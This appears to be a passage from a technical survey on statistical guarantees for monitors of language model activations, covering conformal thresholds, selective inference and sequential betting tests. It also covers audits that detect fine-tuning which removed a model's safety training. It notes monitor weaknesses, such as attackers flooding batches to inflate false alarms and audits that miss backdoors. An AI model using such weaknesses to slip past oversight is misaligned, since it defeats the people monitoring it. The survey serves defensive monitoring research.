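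Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, argue that methods like these are limited to predefined kernels and imprecise estimates. They instead learn several kernels by gradient descent, but on a separate training split. The training objective favors kernels whose statistics are large and not too strongly correlated, because combining two good kernels that detect the same thing adds little. In one experiment, adding a weaker but less correlated kernel to a strong one helped more than adding a stronger but more correlated kernel.

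On the test split, the method computes the MMD estimates of all the learned kernels, removes their correlations, and selects only the components whose signs match those in training. The statistic is the sum of their squares. To set the threshold, the method repeatedly multiplies the terms of each estimate by random signs, which has the same effect as randomly swapping x and y within pairs, and redoes the sign selection each time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most α at any sample size.

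Although the paper calls this step "selection inference", it does not use a truncated distribution. Data splitting keeps the test valid when the kernels are learned by gradient descent, and symmetry keeps it valid when components are selected. When the two distributions are the same, each component is kept about half the time, which roughly halves the threshold. When they differ, informative components are kept more often as the sample grows. Over 1,000 repetitions, the test had more power than MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and the deep kernel of Liu and colleagues on all three two-sample benchmarks. Removing either the selection or the reward for diversity lowered its power.

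### Data carving and data fission

Ordinary data splitting discards the information in the selection half that the selection didn't use. Fithian and colleagues introduced *data carving*, which recovers this information by conditioning only on the outcome of the selection instead of on all the data in that half.

Suppose a detector's score on each half is standard normal under the null hypothesis, and the operator tests the detector only if the first score exceeds 1. With splitting, the second score has to exceed 1.645. With carving, the operator adds the two scores, divides by √2 and compares the result with 2.37, which accounts for the first score being above 1. If a real difference gives each half an average score of 2.12, the power among the cases tested is 68% with splitting and 81% with carving. But carving requires the operator to know the exact selection rule and its effect on the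 distribution. Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data fission* that this is already impossible when someone looks at plots and then removes a few outliers.

Data fission, their alternative, allows any selection rule. Instead of dividing the observations into two groups, it divides each observation into two parts. If X is Gaussian with known covariance Σ, the operator draws noise Z with the same covariance and forms

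f = X + cZ and g = X − Z/c,

where c controls how the information is shared. The covariance between f and g is Σ − Σ = 0, so under the Gaussian assumption they are independent. With c = 1, an observation of 2.0 and a noise value of 0.7 give parts of 2.7 and 1.3. The operator could then train a deep network on all the f parts and test it on all the g parts. Each part has twice the original variance, so for estimating a mean, fission with c = 1 costs as much as giving up half the observations.

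A small error in the assumed covariance can invalidate the guarantee for activations. If the activations have 4,096 independent coordinates with a true variance of 1 and the operator assumes 0.99, the f and g parts have a correlation of about 0.005 in every coordinate. A linear probe trained on the f parts adds up these correlations, so its score on the g parts has a mean of about 0.32 instead of 0. This raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 9%. If the operator assumes a variance of 0.8, the mean is about 7 and a false alarm is almost certain.

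Even when Σ is correct, the two parts are independent only if the data have no true clusters, as *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) notes. Suppose benign prompts fall into topics, each with its own mean activation, and the monitored sample happens to contain more cooking questions than the other sample. Both the f parts and the g parts reflect this imbalance, so a network can learn it from one and detect it in the other. If there are no clusters and all activations are Gaussian with the same covariance, the two samples can differ only in their means, so a deep kernel has no other difference to detect.

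Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, note that the original paper gives independent parts only for Gaussian and Poisson data, and describe their own extensions to many other families of distributions. All of these methods require the operator to know the family, which is a demanding requirement for language model activations.

### P-values for single anomalies

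Selective inference works with neural networks when the network is frozen and the question is whether one flagged input is really unusual. *Deep SVDD* is an anomaly detector that passes an input through a network and flags it if the output lies too far from a fixed centre. In *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD*, Cao, Dang and Vo (2026) compute an input's p-value conditional on the detector having flagged it.

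In the simplest case, the input is a single number, benign inputs are standard normal, and the detector flags anything beyond ±1.96. An input of 2.5 has an ordinary p-value of 1.2%. But only 5% of benign inputs are flagged, so the selective p-value is 1.2% divided by 5%, or about 25%. An input must lie beyond ±3.02 to be significant at the 5% level, so a benign input is flagged and confirmed 0.25% of the time.

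For a real network, Cao and colleagues model each input as a fixed signal plus Gaussian noise with known covariance. Their statistic is the sum of the absolute differences between the flagged input and the average of some benign reference inputs. They fix the sign of every difference, which makes the statistic linear in the data. They also fix the part of the data that is independent of the statistic, so only one number, z, can still vary, and changing it moves the input along a straight line. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is linear on each of finitely many segments of this line. On each segment, the squared distance from the centre is quadratic in z, so they can solve for the values of z at which the detector would flag the input. The p-value comes from a normal distribution truncated to those values.

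The selective p-values kept the false-alarm rate near 5% on simulated data, five tabular datasets and five categories of industrial photographs, while ordinary p-values produced a rate far above 5%. Using all the segments gave more power than conditioning on only the one that contained the observed input.

Ichiro Takeuchi's group at Nagoya University has developed similar tests for other detectors. In *Statistical Test for Anomaly Detections by Variational Auto-Encoders* (2024), the ordinary p-values for example images without a tumour were all 0.000, while the selective p-values were large. *Statistically Significant k-Nearest Neighbors Anomaly Detection by Selective Inference* (Niihori, Katsuoka and colleagues, 2025) flags an input if its nearest benign neighbours are far away in the features of a pretrained network. A Bonferroni correction would have to count every possible set of neighbours,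 about 17 trillion for 10 neighbours out of 100, and had almost no power in the paper's experiments. The selective test kept the false-alarm rate at 5% and detected more anomalies than the other valid tests. However, the image experiments used only 10 of 15 categories, chosen because they appeared to follow a normal distribution. The Python package *si4onnx* (2025) supports selective inference with deep networks.

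Language models don't fit this framework directly. Cao and colleagues note that their derivation doesn't cover self-attention, layer normalisation or the smooth activation function GELU, all common in transformers. An operator could avoid this problem by treating the recorded activations as the input and a small ReLU network as the detector. The activations would then have to be Gaussian with a known covariance, and a thousand activations are too few to estimate even a 512-dimensional covariance matrix well.

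The null hypothesis is also too narrow for varied traffic. In the test for Deep SVDD, every benign input has the same underlying signal and differs only by noise. A harmless prompt on an unusual topic has a different signal, so rejecting the null hypothesis would be correct, but the operator would still count a false alarm. With a frozen detector, the operator can avoid both the Gaussian model and this null hypothesis by comparing the new input's score with the scores of fresh benign inputs.

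## What do conformal methods guarantee for alarms on single inputs?

Conformal methods judge a new input by ranking its score among the scores of a calibration set of benign inputs. If the new input is also benign, the probability of an alarm is at most α, for any detector and any distribution of benign activations. That probability is an average over possible calibration sets. Operators who want the guarantee to hold for the set they collected need at least three times as much data.

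### Ranking a new score among benign ones

Suppose an operator has trained and frozen a detector that gives suspicious inputs high scores. The operator also has a *calibration set* of m benign inputs kept out of training, and computes their scores. For a new input with score S, the *split conformal p-value* is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as S) / (m + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The operator raises an alarm when p is at most α.

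The proof is the permutation argument for a monitored sample of one. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, the m + 1 scores are exchangeable, because one fixed function computed them all. Without ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest) to m + 1, and its p-value is that rank divided by m + 1. Let k be α(m + 1), rounded down. An alarm happens only if the new score is among the k highest, so

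P(alarm | benign) = k/(m + 1) ≤ α.

A tie can only raise the p-value, so the bound still holds with ties. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) also bounds the false-alarm rate from below. Without ties, the rate falls short of the target by less than 1/(m + 1), so it is close to the target when m is large.

The operator computes the threshold once, as the kth highest calibration score, and any input that scores above it raises an alarm. With 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 1%, k is 10.

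Calibrating on fresh activations would have repaired the Gaussian detector that flagged practically all new benign activations, by raising its 5% threshold from 548 to about 1,200. Its false-alarm rate would then have been correct, but it would have been no better at finding attacks.

With m calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), which limits how rare false alarms can be. An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration inputs. With 500, the p-value never falls below about 0.2%, so even a blatant attack can't raise an alarm at the 0.1% level.

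### One calibration set, a million prompts

The guarantee is *marginal*, meaning that the probability in this proof is taken over two random draws, the calibration set and the new input. An operator draws the calibration set once and may then apply the same threshold to a million prompts a day. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, say the guarantee holds on average over many researchers with different data, which may not satisfy any one researcher.

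To see how much the rate varies, let q be the share of all benign inputs that score above the threshold. This is the false-alarm rate the operator will really get. Assume that the scores are independent and have no ties. For each calibration input, let Uᵢ be the share of benign inputs that would score higher than it does. A benign input has a 1% chance of being in the top 1%, a 2% chance of being in the top 2%, and so on, so each Uᵢ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Since the threshold is the kth highest calibration score, q is the kth smallest of the Uᵢ. It exceeds x only if fewer than k of them are at or below x, which gives

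P(q > x) = Σ (m choose j) · xʲ · (1 − x)^(m−j), summed over j = 0, …, k − 1.

This is the upper tail of a Beta distribution with parameters k and m − k + 1. The distribution's mean is k/(m + 1), as in the marginal guarantee.

With 999 calibration inputs and α = 1%, k is 10. The false-alarm rate then averages 1% across operators, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of operators would get a rate above 1%, and about 7% would get one above 1.5%. The relative spread is roughly 1/√k, so with the same 999 inputs it is much larger at α = 0.1%, where k is 1. The probability that an operator's rate exceeds x is then (1 − x)^999, so about one operator in twenty would have a rate above 0.3%. On a million benign prompts a day, that operator would see more than 3,000 false alarms instead of the expected 1,000, and the excess would continue every day because the threshold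 stays the same.

A *calibration-conditional* guarantee limits this risk. The operator chooses a confidence level 1 − δ and uses the rth highest calibration score as the threshold, where r is the largest rank for which P(q > α) is at most δ. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies this rule to activation monitors. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) had already used the exact distribution of ranked scores to set thresholds for any classifier, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the rule implies a minimum sample size. With too few calibration scores, even the highest one doesn't meet the condition on P(q > α).

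The minimum follows from setting r = 1. The sum then has a single term, and the condition is (1 − α)^m ≤ δ, or

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| Target false-alarm rate | Minimum for the marginal guarantee | Minimum for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

For a 5% false-alarm rate, for instance, the chance that none of 59 independent benign inputs scores in the top 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 inputs it is 5.1%, which is slightly too high.

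These minimums only make a threshold possible. With 299 inputs and a 1% target, the expected false-alarm rate is 1/300, a third of the target, so the monitor misses attacks that a less strict threshold would catch. With 1,000 inputs, the operator can set the threshold at the 5th highest score, for an expected rate of 0.5%. With 10,000, the operator can use the 84th highest score, for an expected rate of 0.84%.

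Gao's rule is to abstain if there are too few inputs to set any threshold. The bound holds even when scores tie, as long as only scores strictly above the threshold raise an alarm. Gao notes that the bound requires the calibration units to be independent, whereas the marginal guarantee requires only exchangeability. If an alarm at any step interrupts a whole session, the operator has to count each session as a unit, rather than each prompt.

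The bound also covers only one threshold, chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, with confidence 1 − δ, the guarantee holds for every threshold at once, which lets an operator choose α after looking at the scores. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, their simplest adjustment raises a p-value from 2.5% to 3.8%, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to 0.46%. For a 1% alarm rate, the threshold is the 10th highest calibration score under the marginal guarantee, the 6th highest under the bound for a single α fixed in advance, and the 4th highest under the bound that covers every α.

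### Many decisions that share a calibration set

Fisher's method can combine single-input p-values into an alarm for a whole batch. It adds up −2 log p over the batch and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution, which assumes the p-values are independent. Conformal p-values aren't independent, because they all use the same calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, every new benign input looks slightly unusual.

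The correlation between any two p-values is only 1/(m + 2), but its effect accumulates over many p-values. Bates and colleagues show that when a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set, Fisher's method has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% at a nominal 5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 71%. They derive a corrected version of Fisher's test. The adjusted p-values also solve the problem, because they are independent once the calibration set is fixed.

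An operator testing many inputs can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. (If there are no alarms, the share counts as zero.) The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The operator sorts the N p-values, finds the largest j for which the jth smallest is at most αj/N, and flags the inputs with the j smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite the dependence between conformal p-values, this procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α times the benign share of the batch.

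This guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. In an experiment on credit card fraud with a target false discovery rate of 20%, ordinary conformal p-values gave an average rate of 19.1%, but the rate at the 90th percentile of simulated users was 22.8%. The adjusted p-values, which give a stronger guarantee, lowered the 90th-percentile rate to 20.2% but also reduced the share of frauds detected from 68% to 61%. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the adjustment removed most of the detector's power, reducing detection from 42% to 10%.

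### Refitting with the new input included

Benign data set aside for calibration can't be used to train the detector. *Full conformal prediction* uses all the benign data for both training and calibration. When a new input arrives, the operator adds it to the m benign inputs, trains the detector on all m + 1, scores all m + 1 with that detector, and computes the p-value from the ranks as before.

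The training must be symmetric, meaning that the order of the data doesn't affect the result. Reordering the m + 1 inputs then gives the same detector and reorders the scores in the same way. If the inputs are exchangeable, so are the scores, and the ranking proof applies again. The detector may overfit, but it overfits the new input as much as the others.

With the Gaussian detector, a typical new benign activation scores 1,050 when the fit leaves it out. If the operator adds it to the 1,000 reference activations and recomputes the mean and covariance, its score drops to about 512, close to the average of the rest, and the threshold of about 548 gives roughly the intended false-alarm rate. An extreme outlier also pulls the fit toward itself, but its score can still rise to almost 999, so it remains easy to spot. A more flexible detector may not separate outliers from benign inputs this clearly.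 One that reconstructs all its training inputs perfectly would give every input a score of zero, so the p-value would always be 1.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, describe conformal prediction as a permutation test of exchangeability. The test statistic is the score of the last input, after training on the whole sequence. A permutation test would normally retrain for every order, and 1,000 inputs have 1,000 factorial orders. With symmetric training, the statistic depends only on which input comes last, so one fit and 1,000 scores are enough. They conclude that symmetry saves computation but isn't necessary for validity. The operator can also use a network that depends on the order of its training data, if they retrain it for each shuffle. They can use a classifier trained to separate the new input from the benign ones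 too, but they have to refit it with each of the m + 1 inputs in the role of the new one.

Refitting a neural network even once per prompt takes too much computation when monitoring a busy service. The full conformal method is more realistic for detectors that take little computation to update, such as those based on a mean and covariance, or for a few inputs that merit a careful check.

The guarantee of full conformal prediction is also marginal. It averages over the training data, so the error rate for a particular training set can differ from the target, as *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* (2025) emphasises. The simple Beta distribution doesn't apply here, because the detector changes with each new input. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) obtains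 a conditional guarantee by assuming that small changes to the training data barely affect the fitted model and adding a small margin to the threshold. That assumption is hard to verify for a large network.

### AdaDetect: learning from the traffic being judged

The detectors described so far learn only what benign inputs look like. AdaDetect also uses the new traffic, which may show how attacks differ from benign inputs. The typical setup in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) has 5,000 benign inputs and 1,000 new, unlabelled ones.

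 The method works in four steps.

1. Set aside 1,000 of the benign inputs for calibration and mix them with the 1,000 new inputs.
2. Train a classifier to separate the other 4,000 benign inputs from this mixed pool, without telling it which members of the pool are new.
3. Use the classifier's output to score everything in the pool, and compute a conformal p-value for each new input from the calibration scores.
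4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the 1,000 p-values.

The classifier trains on the inputs it then judges, but unlike in naive reuse, the calibration inputs have the same label in training as the new ones. If a calibration input and a benign new input were swapped, the pool would contain the same inputs, so the classifier would be the same and the two scores would swap too. A benign new input is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the calibration inputs. If the classifier memorises the pool, it raises the scores of both groups alike, whereas if it were trained to separate the calibration inputs from the new ones, memorisation would raise only the new inputs' scores.

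Mixing benign inputs into the pool doesn't spoil what the classifier learns. Let a(x) be the density of attacks and b(x) the density of benign inputs. If 100 of the 1,000 new inputs are attacks, they make up 5% of the pool, and the ratio that an ideal classifier learns is

0.95 + 0.05 · a(x)/b(x).

This rises with a(x)/b(x), so it ranks inputs in the best possible order even though the pool is mostly benign. A real classifier has to learn that order from limited data, which is harder when attacks are rare. Marandon and colleagues note that a detector trained only on benign data can do better in that case.

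AdaDetect controls the false discovery rate, but the share of benign inputs it flags can still vary. With a target of 10% and a batch of 1,000 inputs that includes 100 obvious attacks, the bound is 10% times the benign share, or 9%. That allows about 10 false alarms among the 900 benign inputs, a rate of 1.1%. With 500 obvious attacks, the bound falls to 5% but allows about 26 false alarms among the 500 benign inputs, a rate of 5.3%. An attacker could therefore cause more false alarms for ordinary users by flooding the service with obvious attacks. In a batch with no attacks, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate is the probability of any alarm, and AdaDetect raises one or more alarms in at most 10% of such batches.

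The size of the calibration set matters here too. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, which is low enough to flag an input only if the procedure flags at least ten in total. It would therefore miss a single attack in the batch, however extreme. To flag one input alone, the operator would need 9,999 calibration inputs. The operator also has to wait for a full batch and train a new classifier on it, so AdaDetect is better suited to reviewing past logs than to deciding whether to block a prompt.

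Marandon and colleagues tested AdaDetect on six datasets, with a 10% target and 100 runs per dataset. Each batch of 1,000 inputs contained 100 unusual ones. The table shows the average share of unusual inputs that three of the detectors found. The isolation forest learns only from benign data, while both versions of AdaDetect also learn from the pool.

| Dataset | Isolation forest | AdaDetect, random forest | AdaDetect, support vector machine |
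|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle sensors | 45% | 99% | 85% |
| Credit card fraud | 39% | 85% | 68% |
| Network intrusions | 56% | 99% | 66% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 43% |
| Musk molecules | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| Handwritten 9s among 4s | 0% | 3% | 52% |

The average false discovery rate never exceeded 10%. On the digits, a convolutional network, which is designed for images, found 93% of the 9s when it was trained on the pool and 3% when it was trained only on 4s. The improvement therefore came mainly from the unlabelled data, not from the network's better features.

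None of these datasets contains activations. The random forest found almost nothing in the two with the most dimensions, the molecules with 166 and the digits with 784, so the choice of classifier may matter a lot for vectors of 4,096 numbers. An operator can use the data to choose the classifier, as long as the selection treats the whole pool symmetrically. Marandon and colleagues hold back some of the 4,000 training inputs, run a trial version with the whole pool as the new data, and keep the settings that produce the most alarms.

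### What calibration costs when scores are coarse

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, October 2026) tests the basic split method on deciding which emails to flag as malicious. It compares scores from three models: BERT, which was trained for the task, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, two older general-purpose models that were asked for the probability that an email was phishing. The scores come from the models' outputs, not their activations, but the calibration would be the same for a probe.

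The calibration set had 2,000 legitimate emails, and the test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 malicious ones (phishing or spam). The target false-alarm rate was 1%. In the table, recall is the share of malicious emails flagged, and the ordinary threshold was tuned on validation data.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary threshold | Recall, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal | Recall, conformal |
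|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Calibration barely reduced recall for BERT, but reduced it by about 6 percentage points for Claude and about 32 for GPT-4o. The two general-purpose models lost more because they gave only a few distinct scores, such as 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. All emails with the same score have the same p-value, so a threshold has to flag all of them or none. For GPT-4o, one possible threshold had a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on the test emails and the next one up had 0.1%, so with a limit of 1% the method had to use the stricter one. Bista and colleagues consider this setting unfit for use.

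Two common ways of recalibrating probabilities, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, made no difference for either model. Both preserve the order of the scores and can't separate equal ones.

Chance probably doesn't explain Claude's 4.0% false-alarm rate with the ordinary threshold. At that rate, the threshold would have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, while the 1% target allowed 17. The tuned threshold may have handled ties differently in testing, or the validation emails may have differed from the test emails. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how carefully the conformal p-value handles ties, and an ordinary threshold could handle them the same way.

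Finer scores recovered much of the lost recall. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times with random sampling and averaged the results, the number of distinct scores rose to 105. Recall was 73.2% with 0.5% false alarms, but this took three times the computation. They also tried breaking ties at random, which raised recall to 80.0% with 1.1% false alarms. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random number, so the same email could be flagged one time and cleared the next. A linear probe on activations usually gives continuous scores, which avoids ties unless the operator rounds the scores.

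BERT's scores are fine-grained enough for calibration to help. If 2% of emails are malicious, calibration reduces false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 43 for the reduction. The size of the calibration set had little effect on the average false-alarm rate, but larger sets made the rate vary much less. With 100 legitimate emails, the rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, and with 1,000 the standard deviation was 0.2 points. The Beta distribution predicts this pattern, since its standard deviation is about as large as its mean when the threshold is the highest calibration score.

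## Which guarantees survive when the monitor runs continuously and keeps learning?

A monitor can run indefinitely and keep learning while still controlling its false alarms. To do this, it has to score each new activation with a detector trained only on earlier ones, and its threshold has to account for the possibility of a false alarm at any time. Betting methods meet both conditions. Some limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and others guarantee a long average wait before the first one.

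### Repeated tests with one threshold

False alarms accumulate when an operator repeats a test, as with the hourly batch test described earlier. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% over ten independent batches and more than 99% over a hundred. If the operator instead retests all the data collected so far, the tests share data and the chance grows more slowly. It reaches about 19% after ten equally spaced two-sided tests and still approaches 100% if testing never stops. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that anyone who checks a stable model daily and treats p < 0.05 as an alarm will almost certainly see false alarms within a year.

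Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect on LLM judges, language models that score the output of other models. A judge can change without notice when its provider updates it. Li therefore had the current judge repeatedly score items from a fixed set of 200 that people had already rated, and monitored the gap between its scores and theirs. A common way to monitor such a gap is to run a z-test on a rolling window after every new score. At the 5% level, this test raised false alarms in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, and in 67% on a second dataset, although each stream contained only about 240 scores on these rated items. When Li changed the judge a quarter of the way through, the test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 streams on the first dataset.

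A betting method with a 10% limit on false alarms raised them in 3% of the same unchanged streams. The Page–Hinkley test, a classical method for detecting changes, also stayed within the limit after Li calibrated it on 60 separate streams. But on the first dataset, Page–Hinkley detected a switch to a slightly more lenient judge in only 8% of streams, compared with 97% for the betting method.

Test results also depend on one another if the operator compares every batch with the same reference sample, much as conformal p-values do when they share a calibration set. Suppose the test compares the mean score of m monitored activations with that of n reference activations. Because every result contains the same error in the reference mean, the results for two batches have a correlation of m/(m + n), or 0.5 when the batches are as large as the reference sample. The chance of at least one false alarm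 in ten batches is then about 25%, compared with 40% if the results were independent, but after one false alarm the chance of another in the next batch is 24% instead of 5%. A reference sample ten times as large as each batch would reduce the correlation to 0.09.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

An *e-value* is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. It can be thought of as the payoff of a $1 bet. If nothing has changed, nobody can expect to profit from such bets, so a bettor who turns $1 into $20 has either been very lucky or found a real difference.

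Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, turn this idea into a two-sample test. Activations arrive in pairs, one reference activation x and one monitored activation y. A fictitious bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each pair arrives, the bettor chooses a witness function f, with values between 0 and 1, and a betting fraction λ. The pair then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

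1 + λ · (f(y) − f(x)).

Under the null hypothesis, f(x) and f(y) have the same average, so the expected value of this factor is 1. The table shows four bets with λ = 0.5.

| Pair | f(x) | f(y) | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.97 |

The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit. At the average pace in the table, this would take about 18 pairs.

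*Ville's inequality* guarantees that, under the null hypothesis, the probability that the bettor's wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20, or after some fixed number of pairs if that comes first. Every bet is fair, so the expected final wealth is 1. A more than 5% chance of reaching 20 would alone contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to this expectation, which is impossible. The argument works for any number of pairs, so the operator can check the wealth after every pair and continue for as long as they like.

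When nothing has changed, the bettor usually loses money. For example, a gain of 20% followed by a loss of 20% turns a starting wealth of 1 into 0.96. The expected wealth stays at 1 only because a few lucky runs grow very large.

### Learning from a pair after betting on it

The bets are fair only if the bettor chooses f and λ before seeing each pair. Both choices can depend on earlier pairs in any way, so the bettor can retrain a neural network after every pair. Given the earlier pairs, f is a fixed function, so if nothing has changed, the new x and y are still equally likely to have the higher score.

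In the most extreme form of naive reuse, a bettor would see each pair before betting on it and choose a function with f(x) = 0 and f(y) = 1. Every factor would then be 1.5, and the wealth would pass 20 after eight pairs even if the distributions were identical.

Following the rule also means the data don't need a permanent split into training and test sets, because the bettor tests on each pair before training on it. In the main version of their test, Shekhar and Ramdas estimate the MMD witness function from the earlier pairs, and the test needs no shuffling. The better the bettor predicts the best witness function, the faster its wealth grows.

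A classifier can also supply the bets. Shekhar and Ramdas credit Lhéritier and Cazals with earlier sequential tests that predict which sample each observation came from. In *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022), Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues built e-values from deep classifiers and split the data into several batches instead of one training set and one test set. This increased the power, while the false-alarm rate stayed well below its limit.

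The most general version so far is from November 2026. Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, bets directly with the classifier's probabilities. Let η(a) be the estimated probability that activation a comes from the reference sample. Each pair multiplies the wealth by

4 · η(x) · (1 − η(y)).

A classifier that has learned nothing gives every activation a probability of ½, so the factor is 1. If it gives x a probability of 0.8 and y a probability of 0.3, the factor is 4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 2.24. Under the null hypothesis, x and y come from the same distribution. Let p be the classifier's average probability over that distribution. Since x and y are independent, the expected factor is 4p(1 − p), which is never more than 1. The guarantee therefore holds for any classifier, however badly trained, as long as the same frozen version scores both x and y.

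Ramdas also proves a limit on how fast the wealth can grow. In the long run, no valid test can grow faster than exp(nG) after n pairs, where

G = KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M).

P and Q are the reference and monitored distributions, M is their equal mixture, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. A classifier's growth rate is below G by exactly as much as its average logarithmic loss is above the minimum. Classifiers are usually trained to minimize this loss, so ordinary training also makes the test detect a difference sooner.

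Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the only difference is a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in the monitored activations along one direction. G is then about 0.0225, and an ideal classifier needs about log(20)/0.0225 ≈ 133 pairs to reach a wealth of 20. A real classifier needs more because it has to find the direction first. In Ramdas's experiments with handwritten digits, the whole network kept adapting during the test. In some of the experiments, the kernel test of Shekhar and Ramdas stopped sooner than the new test.

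### Auditing a model against an earlier version

These tests need a fresh reference observation for every monitored one. An auditor who still has access to the original model can generate as many as necessary. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use this to check whether a model's behaviour has changed since its last evaluation. The auditor sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one. A scoring program then rates both answers, for example for toxicity, and each prompt multiplies the wealth by

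[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε,

where b is the original model's score, b′ is the current model's score, and φ is a small neural network trained only on earlier batches.

The tolerance ε changes the null hypothesis from "the two models behave identically" to "no network of this type can produce an average gap of more than ε between their scores." The numerator then averages at most 1 + ε, which is no more than e^ε, so the bettor still can't expect to profit. But the tolerance slows detection, since with ε = 0.0038 the test divides the wealth by a total of e^3.8, or about 45, over 1,000 prompts.

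Richter and colleagues first tested for any change, with ε = 0 and a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate. They trained three open models further to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, with up to 2,000 answers per run. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 4%.

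They then set ε to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. The test still detected all five versions of Llama 3, whose answers had become more toxic after training on unrelated tasks. In a second experiment, they set ε to 0.0072, the estimated effect of adding examples to a translation prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a better translation model in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 answers.

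The audit isn't designed to find backdoors, which change only a model's answers to rare trigger prompts. It compares scores of the answers, not activations. Any further training changes a model's activations, so the same test applied to activations with ε = 0 would probably raise an alarm even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

### Never a false alarm, or rarely one

Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. With a 5% limit, at least 95% of monitors would run forever without a false alarm if nothing changed, so the average run length is infinite. An average run length of 10,000 observations is a much weaker guarantee. If false alarms occurred randomly at a constant rate, there would be about a 10% chance of one in the first 1,000 observations and a 63% chance in the first 10,000.

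The stronger guarantee makes late changes harder to detect. A bettor whose wealth has fallen from 1 to 0.001 during a long quiet period has to multiply it by 20,000, instead of 20, to raise an alarm.

An *e-detector* solves this problem by starting a new bettor, with a stake of 1, at every observation. The Shiryaev–Roberts version adds up the wealth of all the bettors. If r is the return on the latest observation, such as f(y) − f(x), the new total is

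M_new = (1 + M_old) · (1 + λr).

Under the null hypothesis, the expected total is at most the expected number of stakes paid in, even at the moment of an alarm. If the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches 10,000, the expected number of observations by then must be at least 10,000. The threshold is therefore a lower bound on the average run length. The CUSUM version uses the wealth of the richest bettor instead of the total.

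For a service that receives a million prompts a day, an average run length of 10,000 could mean about a hundred false alarms a day. To average at most one false alarm a month, the operator would need a threshold of 30 million. Wealth grows exponentially after a change, so a new bettor takes only about six times as long to reach 30 million as to reach 20.

Farran also starts a new bettor at every observation, but keeps the stronger guarantee by giving each new bettor a smaller stake. The bettor who starts at observation s receives 1/(s(s + 1)), so the stakes add up to 1. With a 5% limit, a bettor who starts at observation 1,000 has to multiply its stake by about 20 million to raise an alarm alone.

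Farran's method monitors whether the relationship between a model's predictions and the outcomes stays the same. It bets on each new observation's rank among all the earlier ones, which is a sequential use of conformal p-values. It raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of 10,000 simulated streams, below the limit of 5%. Four standard drift detectors with default settings did so in more than 90%. Another detector, ADWIN, had a false-alarm rate of only 0.9% and detected sudden changes after an average of 27 observations, compared with 77 for Farran's method. However, ADWIN's guarantee covers only a single window of data, so its false alarms can accumulate in a longer stream.

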